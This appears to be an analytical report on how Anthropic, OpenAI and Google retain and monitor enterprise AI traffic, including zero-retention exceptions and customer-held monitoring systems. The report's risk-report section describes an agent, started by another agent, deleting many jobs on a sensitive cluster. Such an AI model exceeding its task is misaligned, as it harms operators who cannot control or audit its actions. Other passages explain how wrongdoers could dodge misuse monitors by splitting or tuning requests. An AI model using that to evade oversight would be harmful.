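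Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) suggests that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". It cites as evidence that Anthropic's 30-day retention window matched the time limit in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. But that order concerned models, so the matching time limit is weak evidence about access to customers' prompts.

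### Theft

Stored prompts can also be stolen. Anthropic says that by default its employees cannot read retained conversations, and that only a small group of approved reviewers can see them, for example after an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers cannot change records every access. The company also promises to notify customers of breaches in line with their agreements. These measures mainly restrict Anthropic's own staff, and customers have to take most of them on trust.

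In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that outsiders had entered some of its business systems and reached some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations. ZDR would not have prevented this, because it does not cover account details. The incident somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that it keeps prompts apart from its ordinary business records, but a single intrusion is weak evidence. An intruder who did reach the prompts could take up to a month of a customer's work at once, and more where the safety systems had flagged it.

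### Competitors and secret tests

Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a day after Anthropic released the model, The Verge first reported. Babu wrote for Reuters that Microsoft's lawyers were still assessing the retention rule and that the concerns were about customer data and confidential information. At the same time, Microsoft was offering the model to its customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In its sales announcement, Microsoft promoted its own guardrails and monitoring tools as an addition to the model's safeguards.

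Microsoft sells Claude Fable 5 to customers but restricted its own employees' access to it. As a competitor of Anthropic, it had a particular reason for caution. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the worry that an investigation of flagged text could expose that text to a rival. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) describes the measure as a restriction pending legal review, not an outright ban. It also mentions a report that Microsoft had begun cancelling its developers' Claude Code licences in favour of its own GitHub Copilot, so commercial motives may have played some part.

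The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that measures AI systems with reasoning puzzles, refuses because its tests work only if the models have not seen the questions. According to its *ARC Prize Verified*, it requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests. It accepts that some questions may still leak over time, which is why it calls the set "semi-private", and it issues a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 came out, the foundation declined to run its verified tests but offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

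Anthropic says it never trains on retained data without the customer's express permission. If they believe this, most businesses need not fear that their prompts will help train a competitor's model. The promise helps ARC much less, because a leaked question could spoil the test even if Anthropic kept its promise, and ARC could not tell from a high score whether that had happened. ARC's refusal also hurt safety, because it left the public without an independent measurement of one of the strongest models available.

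A company that refuses to use a model can still have its text stored if one of its software suppliers uses that model. Forrester notes that any supplier can switch its product to a model of this class overnight, before customers have assessed it. The firm advises buyers to make suppliers disclose which models they use and to settle data handling and retention in the contract.

### Legal bars and business choices

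Sorted by what they demand of a developer, the objections fall out roughly as follows.

| Rule or concern | May the developer keep a copy? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if necessary for a lawful purpose | The contract, or the developer's own legal ground |
| HIPAA | Yes | A business associate agreement and safeguards |
| Lawyers' confidentiality and privilege | Usually | Terms that keep the text confidential |
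| Protective orders in lawsuits | Sometimes not | The wording of each order |
| Bank customers' details | Yes | A contract and the bank's supervision |
| Bank examiners' findings | Only as part of the service | A contract that forbids other uses |
| Lawsuits, foreign orders and theft | No general bar | How much risk the customer accepts |
| Trade secrets and private test questions | No general bar | The customer's own policy |

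A bank or software company that has promised its clients that no AI provider will store their data must keep that promise, even though no statute required it to make one. According to Forrester, Anthropic's rule overrode the zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, for any traffic sent to the new models. A customer bound by such a promise could renegotiate with its own clients or not use the new models. The promise is more than a preference, but the parties can change it.

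American prosecutors have begun to ask companies to explain missing records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its people and its AI systems did. The memorandum mentions zero data retention but creates no new legal duty. A company can meet the prosecutors' expectation by keeping its own logs while the developer keeps none.

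## What zero retention means in the contracts

A company that keeps its own logs so that the AI developer can keep none needs to check what data the developer may still retain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make different exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR), and an engineer at the company can sometimes lose ZDR coverage just by choosing a different feature.

### Who can have it

Customers ask Anthropic's sales team for ZDR, and Anthropic enables it for one organisation at a time. An organisation is a single account with its own users and settings, so a bank that opens a second account for its insurance arm has to ask again. ZDR covers ordinary requests from the bank's software. It also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when it runs on keys from that account. It does not cover the chat apps in the Team and Enterprise plans, Claude for Excel, or trials that an engineer runs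 in Anthropic's web console. A bank could therefore have ZDR for its loan assistant but ordinary storage when a loan officer pastes the same financial records into Claude's chat window.

OpenAI also approves customers individually and offers them two arrangements. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and answers out of the logs it uses to look for misuse, but features that save text in order to work still save it. ZDR does the same and also overrides any instruction from the customer's software to save a conversation. Without the override, the Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, saves each answer for at least 30 days unless the customer's software turns this off. In return, approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Customers who want OpenAI to store their text in a region outside the United States also need this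 approval.

Google develops the Gemini models and also runs the cloud platform that sells them to businesses. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* mostly lists things customers must switch off or avoid to get zero retention. What Google keeps to detect misuse depends on the contract. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, if a customer signed up under the standard online terms, Google may store prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. An earlier version of Google Cloud's rules let customers on the online terms apply for an exemption through a form, but the form is missing from the current version. Small companies may therefore find it harder than large ones to get zero retention from Google.

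### Features that store text anyway

Some features can't work without storage. In a batch job, for example, the customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, so the developer has to store both. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code-execution tool, which runs programs for the model, for up to 30 days. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. Transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs for customers, stay until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents itself.

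Anthropic applies ZDR strictly in some small cases and leniently in others. It excludes message threads, although it holds them only in encrypted memory and deletes them within an hour of their last use. It includes structured outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format, although it stores the template for that format for up to 24 hours. The template shouldn't contain client data, but a careless engineer could put a name in it. Anthropic warns health-care customers not to put patient details in templates.

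Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using excluded features, so an engineer can use one by accident. Anthropic then stores the text under that feature's own rules and treats the customer as having chosen to step outside ZDR for that data. It does reject most such requests, with an error, from health-care customers who have turned on its HIPAA settings. It could presumably do the same for ZDR customers, so a customer who wants that protection can ask for it or build the block into its own software.

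OpenAI's exclusions look much the same. Batch jobs, uploaded files, saved conversations, hosted agents and vector stores (collections of documents that a model can search) all remain until the customer deletes them. Objects made with the older Assistants API also remain until deleted, and OpenAI then keeps them on its servers for another 30 days. Some features that zero retention permits store data briefly. OpenAI keeps the answer to a background request on disk for about ten minutes, and it keeps spoken answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue.

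Several of Gemini's default settings retain customer data. Google Cloud stores conversations sent through its Interactions API unless the customer's software explicitly opts out. It also caches text, or data computed from it, for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. For some models, Google stores part of this cache on disk, where customer-managed keys do not protect it. A customer can turn the cache off for each project. Customers cannot avoid retention when they use certain other features. Google keeps session data from its Deep Research agent for seven days, queries for answers grounded in Google Search for up to three days, and prompts for answers grounded in Google Maps for thirty days. It removes any link between the Search queries and the customer, and offers a separate search tool to customers who need zero retention.

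Google also sells Gemini through the Gemini API, under different terms. There it keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to detect misuse. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a separate set of logs for the customer's own use, which became the default for projects created from 26 October 2026. A company whose engineers tried Gemini through this service before moving to Google Cloud may have left text there under terms its lawyers never reviewed.

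### Flagged text

Under Anthropic's widest exception to ZDR, it may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session. According to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, this happens when a classifier judges that an exchange potentially breaks the usage policy. A false alarm can therefore start the two-year period as easily as a real attack.

Suppose a bank with ZDR sends 10,000 exchanges a day, and the safety systems flag 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reported for its weapons classifier on real traffic. If Anthropic kept those five exchanges a day for the full two years, it would hold about 3,650 of them, most of them probably innocent but also the ones that looked most sensitive. That is a small fraction of the 7.3 million exchanges the bank would have sent in that time, but retention at that rate would still break a lawyer's promise to clients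 that the AI provider stores nothing.

OpenAI's standing exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse, is much narrower. But OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing, and to apply one of two alternatives. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. OpenAI may impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires that. OpenAI sets no similar condition for imposing Private Retention. A customer choosing OpenAI over Anthropic for its stronger promise should therefore ask for a commitment that the promise will last as long as the contract.

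Google has a comparable power for models it labels "Advanced AI". According to Google Cloud, these are currently Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. To use one, a customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project. By accepting, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and to review them, with human reviewers where necessary, regardless of the customer's earlier choices. This wording makes Google's requirement an instruction from the customer, which may help Google under the GDPR.

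The same model can therefore carry different retention terms depending on who sells it. A company with ZDR at OpenAI can use GPT-6 Astra directly without OpenAI keeping its text for misuse monitoring, but if it uses Astra through Google Cloud, it has all its prompts logged for up to 30 days. Google exempts a project if the model's developer approves, but does not guarantee an exemption.

Google's own models are outside that label, but Google logs the text sent to one of them, a version of Gemini 4 Argon called "Cyber Permissive". Google keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment and turns them into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that software can use to compare texts. Google says these logs meet ZDR standards for customers with a Master Agreement because no person reviews them. A customer that takes "zero retention" to mean that no copy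 exists would disagree.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a customer gets ZDR | Approval for each organisation | Approval, then a setting for the organisation or project | Settings, plus a Master Agreement to avoid misuse logs |
| Features that store text anyway | Batch jobs, 29 days; code execution, up to 30 days; files and hosted agent sessions, until deleted | Batch jobs, files, saved conversations and hosted agents, until deleted | Search grounding, up to 3 days; Deep Research, 7 days; Maps grounding, 30 days |
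| Cached data | In memory, deleted on expiry | Encrypted, up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours, unless the customer turns it off |
| Flagged content | Up to 2 years | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Prompts, up to 90 days, under the online terms |
| How the developer can withdraw ZDR | By designating a Covered Model | By written notice to a particular customer | By labelling a model "Advanced AI" |

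### The Covered Models rule

Anthropic made its exception for whole models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and designated both as Covered Models. The label covers models whose abilities, in cybersecurity for instance, are a substantial step up from earlier ones and raise the risk from misuse. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. By default, it requires storage of every prompt and answer for these models, flagged or not, wherever customers buy them. Older Claude models kept their existing terms, so customers that insisted on ZDR could keep using them.

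When a customer with a ZDR contract sent a request to Fable 5, Anthropic refused it and told the customer, in an error message, to enable data retention. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace in a zero data*, an administrator or owner does this by choosing a workspace (a division of the account with its own keys), selecting 30-day retention and accepting additional contract terms. The change usually takes effect at once and applies only to new requests, and other workspaces keep ZDR.

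The retention setting applies to the whole workspace. While retention is on, the organisation's ZDR no longer applies there, so Anthropic would apparently also store requests that the workspace sends to older models. A careful customer would therefore set up a workspace only for the Covered Models. A customer that has only the default workspace must create a new one anyway, because the default workspace always follows the organisation-wide setting. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic tells ZDR customers to open a separate Azure subscription.

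Soon after the rule took effect, the lawyer Richard Lutkus warned in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026) that many organisations which had set up Fable under ZDR wrongly assumed that Anthropic was keeping nothing. But the refusal makes that mistake hard to make when a company calls the model itself, because someone has to accept the new terms first. The more likely danger is that an engineer accepts them and the company's lawyers never hear of it, or that a software supplier accepts them for its own account.

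### Protections and exceptions to deletion

Lutkus, who points readers to Anthropic's white paper *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, writes that approved reviewers' tools prevent them from exporting or downloading stored text. This limits what a dishonest reviewer could take, but reviewers could still remember confidential information, such as a merger plan. The access log can help detect misuse afterwards if someone checks it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations customer-managed keys and their own record of who has viewed their data. Other customers have to trust Anthropic to check.

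The conditions for human review are also looser than they may seem. Anthropic says that review can happen only through a controlled path, "for example, when content is flagged", which leaves open what else might justify it. The terms for a workspace with retention on are also broad, allowing Anthropic to access the data "for safety and security purposes". Anthropic wrote that it had "instituted" logging of human access, and Lutkus asked whether it had kept such a log before.

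Anthropic describes the storage period as "at least 30 days". It can hold on to flagged text, text that the law requires it to keep, and text under a safety investigation.

### The forecast and the September change

In the August 2026 risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic forecast that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security writer, describes a second reason Anthropic gave for the rule. Attackers had used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. A bank's security chief may find this a better argument than the threat to strangers, since the bank itself would be the victim.

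The same risk report describes an incident at Anthropic involving an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee set an agent to work on a sensitive computing cluster, and a second agent, started by the first, deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the second agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check.

Much of the forecast proved correct. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models, and the next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. OpenAI's promise may have affected the timing, but it can hardly have been the whole cause. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers on the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the monitoring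 records themselves, and that work must have begun well before OpenAI's announcement.

When Anthropic announced EFS in September, it also gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready, and it later added Fable 5.2. Thirty-day retention remains the default for every Covered Model, and the temporary offer does not include the Mythos models. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change. The article described the company as backing away from its requirement after customers pushed back.

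Anthropic allows ZDR only for a customer's own internal business applications, so a bank could use it for an assistant that serves its loan officers but presumably not for a chatbot that serves the public. Anthropic or the cloud platform contacts customers it considers eligible, and others can apply through a form. Some companies with products built on Claude may offer ZDR to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. The usage policy still applies, real-time classifiers still run, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. A customer that builds an important process on ZDR needs a plan for losing it, such as an older model that can take over the work.

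### Finding the real retention period

"Zero" applies to ordinary requests that raise no suspicion, and "30 days" applies to unflagged requests under the Covered Models rule, so a customer cannot tell from either figure how long the developer might keep a particular document. Suppose a bank with ZDR at Anthropic processes the same loan file in several ways. If its software sends the text to an older model as an ordinary request, Anthropic keeps nothing after returning the answer. If the bank sends the text in an overnight batch job, Anthropic keeps it for 29 days, and if the bank uploads it as a file, it may stay until someone deletes it. If an analyst works on it in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, under the bank's Enterprise plan, the transcript can stay for six years by default. That default serves companies that want to inspect their employees' use, and the bank can shorten it. Anthropic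 may keep any version that a safety system flags for up to two years, even where the usual period is zero.

Even the standard retention period for customers without ZDR is unclear. Anthropic's developer documentation describes conversation content as "not retained by default" outside the Covered Models, but the web console setting that keeps text for 30 days is called "standard data retention". The two phrases may refer to different kinds of storage, but a customer should get the retention period confirmed in writing.

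To find its real retention period, a customer has to ask about each route its text takes and then use the longest answer. The useful questions are specific:

- Which account, project or workspace does the promise cover, and who on our side can change the setting?
- Which features that we use store text, for how long, and will the system refuse them or silently accept them?
- What makes a safety system flag an exchange, how much of the surrounding session do you then keep, and can we get a false alarm deleted early?
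- What do you keep that is not text, such as classifier scores, and for how long?
- Can you withdraw zero retention for a new model or for us in particular, and how much notice would we get?
- Which other companies receive the text, including software suppliers, search tools and cloud platforms, and what are their answers to these questions?

A developer's zero data retention (ZDR) terms bind only the developer. Anthropic excludes outside tools and integrations from its ZDR promise, and when a model fetches a web page for a customer, the page's publisher may log the request.

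## Monitoring records that the customer keeps

A developer can look for patterns across a customer's requests without storing them if the customer keeps the records and lets the monitoring software read them. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November.

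Both systems have the customer review misuse on its own account. This suits a bank whose key was stolen, but it protects other people much less well when the customer is causing the harm.

### What the banks asked for

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk were among the customers that helped Anthropic design EFS. The security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi, Wells Fargo and other large US banks belong to the Center. Scott DePasquale, its chief executive, said the eight members worked out who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data. Help Net Security reported this in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

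The banks did not object to monitoring itself, and Anthropic found that its customers now wanted help watching AI agents. They were less sure that Anthropic's automated systems would meet their regulatory standards, and they still wanted their own staff to do any human review. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, described the result: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

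Help Net Security cautioned that the design group was a self-selected set of large buyers. Anthropic stresses the breadth of the group, which included every US bank that regulators class as globally important and a quarter of the Fortune 100, but those are all very large companies. A bank with an overnight security team can take on a new queue of alerts more easily than a software company with forty employees.

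### From request to alert

Suppose the bank with the loan assistant buys Claude Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic and turns on all of EFS. A loan officer's request passes the real-time classifiers as before, and the model answers. A record that Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data" then goes to the bank's cloud storage, such as Amazon S3. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after that transfer. The bank encrypts the record with its own keys, decides who may open it and logs each access.

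Automated monitoring then reads a rolling window of the most recent requests in this traffic. It looks for signs of stolen keys, work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". The bank's security team can collect this from the bank's storage or through an API and feed it into its existing system for security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to open the bank's own records to see what happened.

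EFS consists of three controls that a customer can enable separately: storage in the customer's account, encryption with the customer's keys, and fully automated review. If a bank moves its records to its own account but leaves out automated review, Anthropic's reviewers may still have access to them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the controls, but the cloud provider charges for storage and data transfer. If the bank sends 10,000 exchanges a day at an assumed 100 kilobytes each, 30 days of records take up about 30 gigabytes, which costs around a dollar a month at common storage prices. Long agent sessions would cost more to store, but the main expense will probably be the staff who answer the alerts.

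OpenAI's PSP works in much the same way. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) keeps its content on infrastructure that it controls, and automated systems examine related requests together. For customers that would rather not run their own storage, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content encrypted with the customer's keys, which OpenAI's staff do not have. When PSP finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can check its own records and choose to send OpenAI evidence.

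In the table, "not announced" marks points that the company left out when it announced its system.

| Step | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record goes | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's infrastructure under ZDR; OpenAI's storage in a second version |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it turns this on | The customer, for records in OpenAI's storage; for its own storage, not announced |
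| Who runs the monitoring software | Anthropic, or the cloud platform on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | Not announced |
| Period it covers | A rolling window; length not announced | Not announced |
| Content of an alert | No prompts or answers; full list of fields not announced | Category and severity for OpenAI; a fuller alert for the customer |
| Who receives it | The customer; whether Anthropic also gets a notice, not announced | The customer and, in reduced form, OpenAI |
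| Who may read the text | The customer's staff, if fully automated review is on | The customer's staff; OpenAI only if the customer shares it, or if an image may show child sexual abuse |
| What follows an alert | The customer decides; Anthropic's response if it does nothing, not announced | The customer investigates, and OpenAI may act on its signal |
| How to appeal | Not announced | The customer can send an explanation or evidence |

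The main difference is who learns of a problem. Under EFS as Anthropic announced it, alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. OpenAI keeps its staff from seeing the text, but the company still learns that there is a problem and roughly how serious it is.

### What Anthropic learns from an alert

Anthropic has been much clearer about the text than about the alerts. In September it told customers that alerts go directly to them, but it did not say whether it also receives a notice with the customer's name and the type of activity. For customers who buy directly from Anthropic, it runs the software that raises the alerts, so it could easily count them or record a category for each. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the cloud provider runs the software and the data never leaves its environment, so Anthropic may learn nothing unless AWS or Google tells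 it.

Anthropic probably still learns something from single requests. Under older ZDR arrangements, it kept the results of its safety classifiers. If it does the same under EFS, it will know when a single request scored as dangerous. It would not necessarily know when the software had found a pattern across a hundred mild requests, and EFS is meant to find such patterns.

An older exception could give Anthropic more than a notice. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years "even with ZDR", and it lists no exemption for EFS. Read literally, this rule would let Anthropic store the exchanges that a bank adopted EFS to keep to itself. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's description, in which Anthropic retains no copies and its staff cannot review the content. The exception may cover only what real-time classifiers flag, but a bank should have its contract specify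 what Anthropic may keep.

### What has shipped

The EFS beta is public, but customers have to qualify. Anthropic warns on the request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that filling it in does not guarantee access. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested EFS privately first, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026). Customers can now use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. In September Anthropic also promised EFS for its Claude Enterprise plan, but Pogorelec does not list that plan among the places where the beta runs.

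Customers give up some features under the EFS version of ZDR. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run its hosted agents, because both depend on storage at Anthropic. A customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs (answers in a fixed format) on the Covered Models. Other excluded features, such as file uploads, still work under EFS and still store text, as they do under ordinary ZDR.

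Before the beta opened, AWS told Bedrock customers eligible for EFS that their ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 would last until 31 December 2026. After that date the usual 30-day retention applies. AWS planned to let customers keep the retained records in their own storage under their own keys. A customer that has not set this up by then will presumably have its prompts in AWS's own storage.

OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers in August and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The preview does not give the length of the window, the alert categories or where the software runs, so customers considering PSP should look for those details in the white paper. OpenAI also did not say whether PSP would extend to its models on cloud platforms. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask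 for full ZDR.

Google's closest equivalent is the set of logs that Google Cloud keeps inside the customer's environment for the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. The customer's keys do not protect these logs, and Google does not mention sending customers alerts. So Google learns from the monitoring, but the customer may not, which is nearly the reverse of EFS.

Microsoft helped Anthropic plan EFS for Azure. For OpenAI's models on Azure, it already offers a simpler option that lets approved customers turn off storage for abuse monitoring altogether. This gives them more privacy than either new system, but it rules out searching for patterns across stored requests.

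### A thief with the bank's key

When a thief uses a bank's stolen key, the bank is the victim, and its ordinary logs don't record the thief's requests. Under EFS, those requests should still appear in the bank's storage, because the provider sends a record there after answering each one. The software can compare them with the bank's normal traffic and alert the people who can cancel the key and have a strong reason to do so.

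The main weakness is delay. An alert that arrives on a Friday evening may wait until Monday, by which time a fast attack could be over. Under PSP, OpenAI could step in over the weekend. But the signal might contain only "cyberattack, high severity", without showing that the bank is the victim, and OpenAI could then suspend the bank along with the thief. A category for stolen credentials would prevent that mistake.

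A thief who has taken over the bank's cloud account is more dangerous than one who has only a key for the model, because the first might be able to delete the records and the Safety Cases. Security teams usually guard against this by putting logs in a separate account and blocking deletion for a fixed period, and the bank could do the same.

### A rogue employee

Suppose a bank's programmer uses the bank's AI access to write tools for breaking into a former employer. The bank is again the right party to receive the alert, because it can match a key or login to a person and has the authority to question and dismiss them. Large banks already investigate their staff this way. They should make sure that no employee can delete records or close alerts about their own use.

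The bank will almost certainly stop the employee, but it has less reason to tell anyone else. It would prefer to end the matter quietly, even though the former employer would want to know about the attack. If only the bank receives the alert, the developer cannot warn the former employer or recognise the programmer when he opens a personal account the next day. OpenAI's category and severity labels would not identify him either. Customers could voluntarily report such cases to the developer, but neither company announced a requirement to do so.

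### A customer that is itself the wrongdoer

When the customer is responsible for the misuse, an alert that goes only to the customer helps them evade detection, because they can change their methods until the alerts stop. Banks face the same problem with money launderers, and the law forbids them to tell a customer that they have reported suspected laundering.

Anthropic therefore has to rely on its other defences: the eligibility check, the real-time classifiers and the data it keeps about accounts and requests. The eligibility check probably provides most of the protection. A studio that runs fake dating profiles would struggle to pass as the kind of company that helped design EFS, but a business with a real product and a harmful side activity could pass more easily.

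Software vendors are a harder case, because Anthropic wants EFS to cover outside products that serve eligible customers, and a vendor's alerts will sometimes concern one of its own clients. The platform that hid scientists' text behind a ZDR service reached Claude as a client of other companies. Those companies may have done nothing wrong, but each would have had to choose between keeping a paying client and acting on an alert that it could ignore without consequence.

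OpenAI can act in this case without the wrongdoer's cooperation, which is the strongest argument for PSP. But it has little evidence to act on. In the invented example used earlier, an alarm set at 9 signs flagged about 390 accounts, and only about 10 were malicious. Suspending them all would cut off about 380 honest customers. If OpenAI asked each customer to explain, a wrongdoer could make up a story. A refusal to share the text would be weak evidence of guilt, since a law firm with privileged papers would refuse too. So OpenAI needs to make its alerts far more accurate than those in the example or reserve enforcement for the most severe ones.

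The same figures favour EFS when the customers are honest. Each of the 380 customers receives one false alarm, which its staff can clear by looking at their own work. They already know, for example, whether a flagged user is a virologist.

### An attack spread over several customers

Suppose a thief holds keys from ten companies and spreads 300 malicious requests evenly across them, so each company's record contains 270 honest requests and 30 malicious ones. As before, a weak sign of misuse appears in 1% of honest requests and 5% of malicious ones. Each record should contain about 4.2 signs on average (2.7 from the honest requests and 1.5 from the thief's), compared with 3 in a record of 300 honest requests. If the alarm is set at 9 signs, each company has about a 3% chance of getting an alert, and the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is about 25%. If the thief sent all 300 requests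 from a single account, the chance of an alert would be about 96%.

Adding up the ten companies' counts would help little. The total should be 42 signs instead of 30, an excess that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time, and nobody would know in advance which ten companies to include. An investigator needs something that connects the requests, such as the same piece of code, target or network address. No single customer can see those connections, and a customer that got an alert would see only a tenth of the attack.

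Customer-held records can also prevent the developer from seeing an attack spread across several accounts. When Anthropic announced EFS, it did not say whether its software would compare accounts belonging to different customers once each customer holds its own records. It could still compare network addresses and volumes, since neither is text. On Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, AWS and Google would each see at most the part of the attack that ran on their own platform.

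PSP gives OpenAI slightly more, because OpenAI might notice similar alerts at several companies in the same week and ask them to share details. But it could do this only if the companies' own records had set off alerts. Google's "shingles", the short overlapping fragments it makes from logged text, would suit this problem better, because the same passage produces the same fragments at two companies. Google does not say whether it compares these fragments between customers. Customers such as banks could also exchange Safety Cases with one another, perhaps through the Center that helped design EFS. A Safety Case contains no prompts, so this would carry less legal risk than exchanging text.

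### Who can check the records and the software

The customer and the developer each have to trust the other about something they cannot easily see. The developer depends on records that the customer controls, and a dishonest customer could delete the requests from a day when it misused the model, or withdraw the key that lets the software read them. Even an honest customer could weaken the monitoring by keeping too little data. The Stack reported that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so it matters whether Anthropic sets a minimum period for EFS.

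A developer could detect deletion without holding any text. It could compute a fingerprint of each record together with the previous record's fingerprint, so that each fingerprint depended on all the earlier ones, and keep only the latest. If the customer later removed or altered a record, the chain would no longer produce the fingerprint that the developer held. A simpler check would compare the number of stored records with the number of requests on the customer's bill. The name "Sealed Safety Data" suggests that Anthropic does something similar, but it announced no such check in September and did not explain what happens to a customer whose records are incomplete.

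The customer needs to know that the monitoring software looks only for serious misuse. The customer's own encryption keys keep out people without permission, but the software has to decrypt the text to read it, so the keys don't show what it is looking for. An access log can show which records the software opened and when, so a bank could spot software that repeatedly opened old files. The log cannot show whether the software was searching those files for stolen keys or for product plans. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the data to train models or classifiers, and OpenAI says that it does not train on business customers' data without their consent, but customers have to take both assurances on trust.

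Azure customers can make a small check of this kind by opening the technical settings of their own service and looking for a field called "ContentLogging", which reads "false" only when storage for abuse monitoring is off. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, values this check because the customer does not have to rely on an approval email. The customer still relies on Microsoft to report the setting accurately. With the developer's permission, a customer of EFS or PSP could send a harmless imitation of an attack to see whether an alert arrives. This would show whether the monitoring misses attacks, but not whether it looks for too much.

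Help Net Security also pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the rolling window, which customers would need to judge how well an attacker could hide by working slowly. Anthropic has a plausible reason to keep the figure private, since attackers could use it to decide how slowly to work. It could share the figure in confidence with customers or an outside auditor, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named an auditor for its monitoring when it announced its system. Confidential computing runs a program in protected hardware that can prove which program is running, so customers could check for themselves that the software is the version they agreed to.

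## Inspecting data without letting people read it

A bank's own encryption keys protect its monitoring records only until the monitoring software decrypts them. After that, whoever controls the machine may also be able to read them. Running the model exposes text in the same way. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats full access to the decrypted text as a requirement for running a model.

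Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of the documentation for OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP), reports that OpenAI cannot decrypt a record with its key alone if the customer has turned on its own keys. The record still has to be decrypted before a detector can compare it with others. Four techniques, which differ greatly in cost, limit what people can learn at that point.

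### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program in protected hardware called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read it. The hardware also produces signed evidence of which program is running, a step called remote attestation.

Suppose the bank wants to send a loan file to a model that runs this way.

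1. The protected program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and never lets the private key out.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, called a measurement. It puts the measurement and the public key into a document and signs it.
3. The bank's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version the bank has agreed to.
4. It encrypts the loan file with the public key, so only the protected program can decrypt it.
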